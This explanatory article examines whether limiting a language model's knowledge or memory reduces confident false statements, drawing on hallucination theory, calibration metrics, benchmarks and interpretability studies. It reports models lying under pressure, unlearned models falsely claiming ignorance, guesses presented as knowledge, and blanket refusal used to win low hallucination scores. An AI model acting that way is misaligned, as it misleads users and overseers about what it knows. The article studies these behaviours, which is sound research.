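# Whether limiting a model's knowledge or memory reduces confident false statements

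## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to generate new text by predicting what is likely to come next. These models answer many factual questions correctly, but they also state falsehoods in the same confident tone. Researchers call these confident false statements "hallucinations" or "fabrications". One proposed remedy is to give a model less knowledge or less memory, so that it admits ignorance or looks the answer up. The main objection is that a model with more gaps in its knowledge has more opportunities to make up answers.

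In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model could have given the right date, an invented date, or "I don't know". An invented date has roughly a 1-in-365 chance of being right, yet training tends to reward guessing because most tests give no credit for not answering.

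A closed-book question is one that a model must answer without a document, database or search tool, so the answer has to come from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The facts a model can produce this way are its parametric knowledge. Abstention means declining to answer. Retrieval means fetching documents or facts from outside the model while it answers. With retrieval, a system that detects a gap in its knowledge can treat abstention as a cue to search instead of stopping.

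### Lacking a fact, recognising the lack, saying so

"I don't know" is a truthful reply only if three separate conditions hold: the model lacks the answer, something in its processing distinguishes the question from ones it can answer, and the reply reflects that distinction.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist. Models wrongly affirmed that such a concept existed 16.2% of the time when asked whether it did, but they invented a meaning for it 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. So a model may correctly say that a concept does not exist when asked directly, yet still define it when the question assumes it exists. Caution can also be indiscriminate, since the models that abstained most on non-existent concepts tended to abstain relatively often on real ones too.

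Conversely, a model can claim not to know something that it still holds. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this "masked knowledge". An answer of "I don't know" therefore does not prove that a fact is gone, and a researcher who tries to remove one needs some other test.

Measuring recognition requires a record of what the model knows, which nobody can read directly from the weights. *BeHonest* (2024) approximates this record by sampling several answers to the same question. Its self-knowledge rate is the share of all questions that the model either knows and answers correctly or doesn't know and refuses. A model that refuses every question scores the share it doesn't know, so one that lacks 90% of the answers scores 90%. A high score from a model that knows very little may therefore reflect only blanket refusal.

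### Calibration

Recognition comes in degrees, and calibration is the usual way to measure it. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the older example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

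The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them, and 42 of those (70%) are right, so the gap is 0.20. It assigns 50% confidence to the other 40, and 16 of those (40%) are right, so the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16, and a lower ECE is better.

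A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example gets 58 of its 100 answers right, so if it gave every answer 58% confidence, its ECE would be zero. Li and colleagues therefore treat the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which they call selective prediction, as a distinct property. They also note that ECE is sensitive to the width of the groups.

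Researchers can measure a model's confidence in more than one way. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each. They asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and separately asked each question 100 times to see how often the most common answer came up. Stated confidence rose with accuracy but consistently exceeded it. For o1-preview, the best-calibrated model, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy.

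Calibration, by definition, does not require much knowledge, and this is the best theoretical support for the proposed remedy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the article accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can simply respond that it has none, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is. But the example assumes a clear boundary between what a model can and can't answer. A model with scattered gaps in a subject it otherwise handles has to make the same estimate as the model with some Māori.

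### Error, guessing and honesty

Under the usual definition, a model that invents a birthday is not lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. A model that always gives the same wrong date, whether or not it is pressured to deceive, is therefore inaccurate but honest.

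They also measured accuracy and honesty separately, and found that more knowledge did not bring more honesty. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). Because the experiment measured lies under pressure, it doesn't show how often models guess without that pressure.

DeepSeek's three dates don't fit "lie" or "sincere error" well. The date changed with each attempt, which suggests the model had no stable belief to contradict. But it had been told to answer only if it knew the date, so by giving a bare date it presented a guess as knowledge and misreported its own state. Li and colleagues' broader definition of honesty covers this case. It requires self-knowledge (recognizing what one does and does not know) and self-expression (reporting that faithfully). The definition of honest unlearning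 builds on the same two requirements. The broader definition is more useful for judging limits on knowledge, because a model that lacks a fact has no belief about it to contradict and can fail only by misreporting its ignorance.

A wrong guess is not a confident false statement if it is worded as uncertain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), from Google Research, treats hallucination as confident error. It proposes "faithful uncertainty", wording that matches the model's own uncertainty, as a third option besides answering and abstaining. Many benchmarks have no category for such answers. Wei and colleagues, for example, grade an answer as incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even if it is hedged, so their counts of wrong answers can include some statements that were not confident.

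### The accounting

Assume for simplicity that a model answers correctly whenever it knows, and that its guesses are always wrong. False answers then have a single source:

false answers (share of all questions) = share of questions unknown × rate of guessing on unknown questions

A model that lacks 40% of the answers and guesses on half of those gives false answers to 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of all questions. If its knowledge is limited so that it lacks 90% of the answers, and it still guesses on half of those, false answers rise to 45%. To keep them at 20%, the guessing rate must drop to 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 22%. Limiting knowledge therefore reduces false answers only if the guessing rate falls by a larger factor than the unknown share grows. In this example, it must fall by a factor of more than 2.25.

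Two models that give equally many false answers can also differ greatly in usefulness. The first model gets 60 questions in 100 right and the second gets 10. Unless retrieval supplies the missing 50, the user loses those correct answers without getting fewer false ones.

Every attempted answer is right or wrong, so the share of questions answered falsely equals the share attempted minus the share answered correctly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) uses this identity to show that when the available information lets a model answer only a small share of questions correctly, a model that attempts a large share must give many false answers. Extra computation at answering time cannot raise the limit that the available information sets on correct answers.

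Real models violate both assumptions. On a four-option test, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so the formula overstates the number of false answers by a third. Models also learn false claims, so removing "knowledge" may remove errors. They sometimes abstain on questions they could have answered correctly, which makes the unknown share look larger than it is.

Published results show that models with similar knowledge can guess at very different rates. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA its o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, a negligible difference in knowledge, but their error rates were 75% and 26%. Dividing errors by all the questions not answered correctly gives guessing rates of about 99% and 33%. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B matched the reference descriptions equally often (38.8%), but gave false answers at rates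 of 30.0% and 58.7%, because Llama abstained more.

A less knowledgeable model can even give fewer false answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 expert-level closed-book questions and told them that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% right and answered falsely on 81% of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right but answered falsely on only 26% of the rest. That works out to about 49 false answers per hundred questions for GPT-5 and 22 for Haiku.

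The pattern persists in late-2026 models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of the same test, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and gave false answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right. If the net score is still right answers minus wrong ones, as originally defined, Fable gave false answers to about 22% of all questions, while Carbon gave false answers to about 5% and correct answers to about 59%.

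All these comparisons are between different developers' training choices. They show that guessing can vary independently of knowledge, but not that removing knowledge from a given model makes it guess less, which must be true for the remedy to work.

A low rate of false answers is not impressive on its own, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and that a system that answers only from a question-answer database and a calculator, and declines everything else, would not hallucinate either. Jackson and colleagues calculated that a model abstaining on every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model judging by its name, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. That figure is equally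 consistent with good recognition of its limits and with blanket refusal.

### Three denominators

"The rate of false answers" can mean a share of all questions, a share of attempted answers, or a share of the questions not answered correctly. The choice can change which of two models has the lower rate. The first two rows below are the invented models from the break-even example, and the other two are real models from the SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated by division.

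| Model | Right | False | Abstained | False, of attempted | False, of not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks 40%, guesses on 50% of those | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Lacks 90%, guesses on 22% of those | 10 | 20 | 70 | 67 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 61 | 98 |
| Claude-3-haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 79 | 21 |

The two invented models give wrong answers to the same share of all questions. Wrong answers make up a much larger share of attempted answers for the model with less knowledge, but a much smaller share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Claude-3-haiku does much better than GPT-4o on the first and third of these measures, but the answers it attempts are less likely to be correct.

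Jackson and colleagues use the third denominator for what they call the hallucination rate. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for healthcare assistants, in effect uses it too, since it counts refusals as incorrect responses and reports the proportion of incorrect responses that were not refusals. Under the simplifying assumptions above, this figure equals the rate of guessing on unknown questions. It is a good measure of a model's tendency to guess, but it is risky as the only measure of a limit on knowledge, because it leaves out the increase in unknown questions. If the unknown share rises from 40% to 90% while guessing falls from 50% to 30%, this figure improves by 20 points, but false answers rise from 20 to 27 per hundred questions.

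Measuring false answers as a share of attempted answers has the opposite bias. It makes a limited model look worse because the model gives few right answers to offset its errors, and a model can improve its score by answering only the easiest questions. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, therefore insists on reading accuracy among answered questions together with coverage, the share of questions answered. Şenol's method asks a model to list and rate the information a question requires before committing to an answer. Across eleven models, it cut false answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions and from 13.1% to 10.3% of answered questions, while coverage dropped to 87.6%. Şenol classifies about 69% of the resulting abstentions as lost value.

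Someone who will ask a system every kind of question needs to know the share of all questions it answers falsely, along with the number it answers correctly. The share of attempted answers that are false is more useful for deciding whether to believe a single answer.

### The four kinds of limit

The first option is never to teach the model the facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces the names of people, places and events in the training text with placeholders, so that the model cannot attach facts to them. The second is to keep facts in an external database and train the model to fetch them, leaving its weights to handle language. The third, unlearning, changes a model after training so that it no longer produces chosen knowledge (the forget set) but keeps the rest (the retain set). The fourth restricts what a system remembers of past conversations, without changing the weights.

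## Why gaps in knowledge become false answers

A gap in knowledge does not by itself explain a false answer, because a model can respond "I don't know" instead. The best-known explanation, from Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, follows the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers turn the resulting base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors for statistical reasons, even from flawless text, and that many of these errors remain after post-training because tests reward guessing.

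### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with deciding whether a statement is valid, a task that looks easier than writing one. In their "Is-It-Valid" test, half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can classify these statements without extra training because it assigns a probability to every statement it might produce. It classifies a statement as valid if that probability is greater than one divided by the number of plausible errors.

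How well a model can do depends on the subject. A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. In OpenAI's article on the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare this to labelling photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to label the photographs "cat" or "dog", but not with the pet's birthday.

The central result connects judging with generating. For a base model that answers questions:

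error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses ÷ false responses) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's responses that are false, and the misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid statements that it gets wrong. The ratio is the number of valid responses to a question divided by the number of plausible false ones. A birthday question has two valid responses (the date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, so the ratio is about 0.005. The last term, δ (delta), measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all responses above the cutoff and how often those responses occur in the training text.

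If the model gives a false response a probability above the cutoff, it misclassifies that response as valid and also generates it with that probability. Now suppose the model gives a valid response a probability below the cutoff, and so misclassifies it as false. If δ is small, the model must give the responses below the cutoff about as much total probability as they have in the training text. Almost all of those responses are false, so most of that probability goes to false ones. The factor of 2 in the bound appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the test.

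Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its guesses evenly over the year, and that the training text always gives a date. The model assigns each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so it classifies every date as false. It therefore misclassifies only the valid half of the test, a rate of 50%. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 0.005, so at least 99.5% of the model's answers must be false. The actual share is 364/365, or 99.7%.

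The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect that it is. If a base model gives the responses above the cutoff too much probability in total, scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its fit to the training text, and pretraining optimizes for that fit. They also cite measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs.

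The bound allows a model to avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, because δ is then large. Suppose the training text answers 80% of birthday questions with a date and 20% with "I don't know". The model puts all of its probability on a response that makes up 20% of the text, so δ is 0.8. Its misclassification rate is 40%, which puts the bound slightly below zero. But the model never answers a question correctly, and it fails to match the distribution of real language, which is the goal of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues cite related work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to produce the full range of valid output.

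### Facts that appear only once

The general bound depends on the misclassification rate, which nobody knows in advance. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace it with the singleton rate, which a researcher could calculate by counting. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Replies of "I don't know" do not count as answers. In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, so nothing else in the text helps to predict it.

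Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many facts never appear. In a random sample, the share of items that occur exactly once estimates the probability that the next item will be one the sample lacks, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the work, calls this probability the "missing mass". The theorem concerns questions whose answers the model never saw, not the facts it saw once, which it may well have memorised.

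With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on N examples satisfies:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (false responses per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday examples and 20% of them are singletons. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. The error rate of a calibrated base model is then at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. A companion result shows that this bound is close to the best possible, since an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in this example. But the bound is only useful with a lot of data. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.90, which makes the bound negative.

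This result counts against limiting a model's knowledge by training it on less of the same text. A smaller sample leaves more facts unseen, so a calibrated base model errs more. But if the training text answered rare questions with "I don't know", there would be few singletons and the bound would fall towards zero. The theorem does not cover questions about a subject that a developer has deleted entirely, because those questions no longer resemble the training data.

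Some errors are not caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in writing before answering, spelled the word out and found the single D. Kalai and colleagues classify DeepSeek-V3's error as a poor model of the task. Limiting a model's knowledge would not prevent such errors.

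### Why guessing pays on tests

Post-training could in principle teach a base model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that guesses on 10,000 birthdays it doesn't know can expect about 27 points and will state about 9,973 false dates, while a model that admits ignorance each time scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

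They propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an error costs k points, "I don't know" earns zero, and the model's chance of being right is p. Answering then has this expected score:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

The average gain from answering is above zero only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). A test designer who wants a confidence threshold of t can therefore set the penalty k to t ÷ (1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

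In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini abstained on only 1% of the questions and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%, so for every hundred questions o4-mini got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. It ranks higher on accuracy alone, but subtracting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer reverses the ranking.

On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues deduct one point for each error, which implies that a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. They have suggested halving the penalty in a later version, which would lower this threshold to a third. They do not tell the model in the instructions how much worse an error is than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues object to such unstated penalties, because a model that answers at 40% confidence and one that answers only at 60% or higher may both be following the instructions sensibly.

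Right-or-wrong grading also rewards a model that looks answers up for guessing when its search finds nothing conclusive. Replacing a model's stored facts with a search tool therefore doesn't by itself change what the model does when the search fails.

### How far the theory reaches

Co-author Santosh Vempala called the work by Kalai and colleagues "entirely theoretical" when he introduced it in a talk. Its singleton theorem applies only to facts that nothing else predicts. Many real facts are partly predictable (a person's name, for example, gives some clue to their nationality), and a model can do better on those than the theorem allows. The theorem also assumes a calibrated base model. Post-training can break that calibration, so the singleton rate does not predict how often a finished assistant will state falsehoods.

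*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same problem, points out that the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 has no notion of truth apart from the training source. Under that framework's definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues partly address this limitation in the 2025 paper by dividing plausible statements into valid and false ones independently of the training text, so a true statement can be valid even if no document contains it. They add that the bound holds under either definition, because a false statement cannot have support in a text without errors.

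The claim about incentives is harder to test. The mathematics shows what a model would do if it maximised its score, but it doesn't measure how much the usual benchmarks shape post-training. OpenAI's own results suggest that this influence has limits. Its newer model abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions when, by the paper's count, nearly all the major benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. A developer can evidently train a more cautious model before the benchmarks change.

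### Is partial knowledge worse than none?

In OpenAI's Māori example, only the model that knows some Māori has to judge its confidence, which suggests that partial knowledge may be worse than none. If so, false answers should be most common at some intermediate level of knowledge, and removing a model's remaining knowledge of a subject should reduce them.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this idea but do not prove it. They support the example with the claim that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. The closest result in the paper is that a model with no knowledge of a language can be calibrated (δ = 0) by giving every possible string the same probability. Like the model that spreads its guesses over the year, it is still almost always wrong. Calibration only makes its confidence low, and it will decline to answer only if its training also makes it decline when confidence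 is low. None of the theorems compares a model with partial knowledge to one with none.

Whether partial knowledge produces the most false answers depends on whether a model's guessing rate falls sharply when it knows nothing about a subject. As a hypothetical example, suppose one model knows half of the answers in a subject and another knows 95%, and each guesses wrongly on 40% of the questions it can't answer. They give 20 and 2 false answers per hundred questions. A model with no knowledge of the subject gives none if it declines every question, so partial knowledge is the worst case. But if it also guesses 40% of the time, it gives 40 false answers, and having no knowledge is the worst case.

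Such a collapse is more likely when a model lacks a whole language, because the words themselves are unfamiliar. It is less likely when the model lacks a single fact, such as Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek-V3 had no usable knowledge of the date, but it had learned what a birthday is and what form the answer should take, and it produced three dates. A model is in much the same position if developers remove facts from it but keep its command of language. The Māori example doesn't settle whether such a model has some internal signal that marks the missing facts, so that would have to be tested.

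Related knowledge can also supply the material for a wrong answer. *Lecture 9*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes asking Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for. One candidate answer was the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, whose abbreviation is PG&E, and another was a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" that does not exist. In the first, the model seems to have filled the gap with a fact about a similar abbreviation. Adding facts doesn't consistently reduce hallucination either. In an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Kalai and colleagues, further training on new information lowered the rate of hallucination at first and later raised it.

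### Knowledge and guessing in models of different sizes

Model size is a rough stand-in for knowledge. Among models with publicly available weights, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises clearly with size, but larger models do not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The hallucination rate is the number of false answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly. Two of Nvidia's smaller models, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, had better net scores than other models of similar or larger size.

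Results for very small models vary even more. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports net scores for several models with fewer than two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A later Artificial Analysis article (2026) compares MiniCPM5-2B, from the same Chinese developer, with larger models. The table shows percentages of all questions, except for the hallucination rate and the net score (right minus wrong). Several entries are calculated from the published scores, and all the results predate the October 2026 revision of the test.

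| Model | Parameters (billions) | Right | False | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 | under 6 | about 89 or more | about 89 or more | −89 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1 | about 1 or fewer | about 1 | 1 | −1 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6 | 8 | 20 | 22 | −12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 16 | 69 | 82 | −53 |

MiniCPM5-1B seems to achieve its 1% hallucination rate by refusing nearly every question. Its net score is −1, and the two figures are consistent only if the model gets at most about one question in a hundred right. When a user on OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* page asked why the model was beating much larger ones, a reply that appears to come from the developer also attributed such results to small models often refusing questions they cannot answer.

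The partial-knowledge hypothesis correctly predicts the MiniCPM5 results in the table, where the model with more knowledge gives about twenty times as many false answers. The Qwen results contradict it, because the model with almost no knowledge gives the most. The most informative comparison is between MiniCPM5-1B and OpenBMB's earlier, slightly larger MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B. The earlier model's net score of −85 means that it answered at most 7 or 8 questions in a hundred correctly. It gave at least 85 false answers per hundred questions, against about one for MiniCPM5-1B. Since both models know very little of what the test covers, the difference must come mainly from how readily they guess.

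Larger models can be cautious too. In the October 2026 revision of the test, Artificial Analysis reports the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most capable models. Argon is not among the top three on net score, which implies that, if the score is still defined as it originally was, Argon answers no more than about half of the questions correctly.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of knowledge. A larger model usually also reasons better, follows instructions more reliably and may estimate its own confidence more accurately. Developers train models of different sizes on different data and reward them differently for abstaining. Some models also reason before answering. In the table, Artificial Analysis ran the two largest models with such reasoning and the two smallest without it. The models' hallucination rates also cover different sets of questions,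 because a large model fails mostly on obscure questions while a small model also fails on easier ones. To isolate the effect of knowledge, an experimenter would have to train two models of the same size in the same way, withhold a known set of facts from one, and compare their answers to questions about those facts. Removing names from the training text comes much closer to this than comparing a small model with a large one.

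## How a model detects and reports that it does not know

Two internal signals could help a model recognise that it lacks a fact. A familiarity signal would show that the model recognises the name or topic in the question. A correctness signal would show that the answer it is about to give is right. Researchers have found familiarity much easier to detect inside a model, but it is a poor guide when the model has learned a lot about a subject without learning the particular fact.

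### The familiar-name circuit

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models, answers a question or declines. They broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each tend to appear with a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others.

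One test used Michael Batkin, a name the model did not know. When the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, without chat formatting, it filled in "pickleball". When they asked which sport he plays, as a user would ask an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

In the chat setting, the model refuses by default. Features that are active in almost any chat prompt switch on a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to become active whenever a name appears, strengthen that group. If the model recognises the name, as with Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the refusal, and the model answers "basketball". On this account, the model declines because it fails to recognise a name, not because it has checked for the fact and found it missing.

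The researchers tested the account by turning features up and down. Turning up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question weakened the "can't answer" features, and the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. Turning down the "known answer" features in the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. But turning up the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question.

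The same mechanism can produce a false answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and the model refused when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model could not reliably name one of his papers.

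This evidence comes from a few prompts to one model, and the researchers chose cases where their method had worked. They also had to push the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, which suggests the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

An earlier experiment on other models also supports the finding. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the models' middle layers, they found some features that were active almost only for known names and others that were active almost only for unknown names, across all four subjects. "Michael Jordan" activated a "known" feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an "unknown" one.

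Ferrando and colleagues then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. Boosting the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly all of them. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce that feature, but only slightly when they boosted the "known" feature. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found these features in the base model, before any chat training, so pretraining seems to supply the familiarity signal and post-training seems to connect it to refusal.

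Post-training does not always connect a model's internal signs of not knowing to what it says. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. In every model, simple statistics of internal activity, taken before the first word of the answer, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 or more. AUROC here is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen famous name above a randomly chosen invented one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models refused twice and hedged once.

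The smallest Bielik model also shows that a model can recognize a name while knowing little about the person. Its internal activity separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it answered consistently and correctly about none of the 42 famous athletes under strict grading and 6 under more lenient grading. The largest model scored 19 and 33, respectively. These results come from a single-author preprint by Brzezinka, and the strict grading failed some answers that the length limit had cut off.

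*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split among models asked about people of varying fame. Refusals were common for little-known groups and rare for famous ones, but some models wrote a confident biography every time.

### Probes for correct answers

A familiarity signal may be enough for a model to decline the Michael Batkin question, but the Karpathy question needs a signal about the answer itself. Researchers look for one with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing a question. The researchers ask the model many questions, record its hidden states and label each question by whether the model answered correctly. In one simple version, they subtract the average state for wrongly answered questions from the average for correctly answered ones, which gives a direction.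 The further a new question's state lies along that direction, the more likely the probe rates a correct answer to be.

The idea goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question. Classifiers trained only on trivia questions were often poorly calibrated on other tasks, and mostly gave probabilities that were too low. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they gave low probabilities to every passage. Larger models separated known from unknown questions better on new tasks. Training on more varied questions improved calibration, but the classifiers then tended to be overconfident.

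Later work has mostly confirmed that probes transfer poorly. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) found that probes on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B did poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), which tested newer Qwen and Gemma models, calls probes "brittle". In *No Answer Needed* (2025), probes trained on trivia could not predict which arithmetic problems a model would solve.

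Probes transfer better between similar tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on one set of maths problems worked well on another. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested probes for a different property, whether a question is answerable. Probes trained on one set of unanswerable maths problems reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 on a second set. Probes trained on questions whose answers nobody knows scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on unanswerable maths problems, which is about chance.

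Results also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared correctness probes with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. On new datasets, the probe for a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over the baseline, while the probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than the baseline on average. Long written reasoning may weaken the signal further. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reached an AUROC of only 0.64 at high reasoning effort, and a more flexible probe recovered some of the loss, reaching 0.76. A developer who limits a model's knowledge therefore cannot assume that a probe trained beforehand will still work.

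Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that correctness is hard to read from a model's hidden states because they mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. For example, a model may have learned a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago. That link can help it complete a sentence about where he studied, but can also lead it to say that he was born there.

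Researchers gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 incomplete factual sentences and sorted its errors by whether they depended on what the model had learned about the sentence's subject. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

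The best probe separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with only 0.69 for associated errors. Some of this gap arises because Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their similarity to correct recall. But the subject's popularity, which they did not use to sort the errors, gave the same pattern (AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.48).

Some errors occur even though the model holds the fact. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes errors in which a model retrieved too little about the subject from errors in which it retrieved the right answer but did not select it. The second kind made up 78% of Llama 2's errors and 33% of those of GPT-J, an older model. These shares are rough because the paper counts an answer as retrieved if it ranked in the top 1% of the model's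 vocabulary at any layer.

### Training a model to say "I am unsure"

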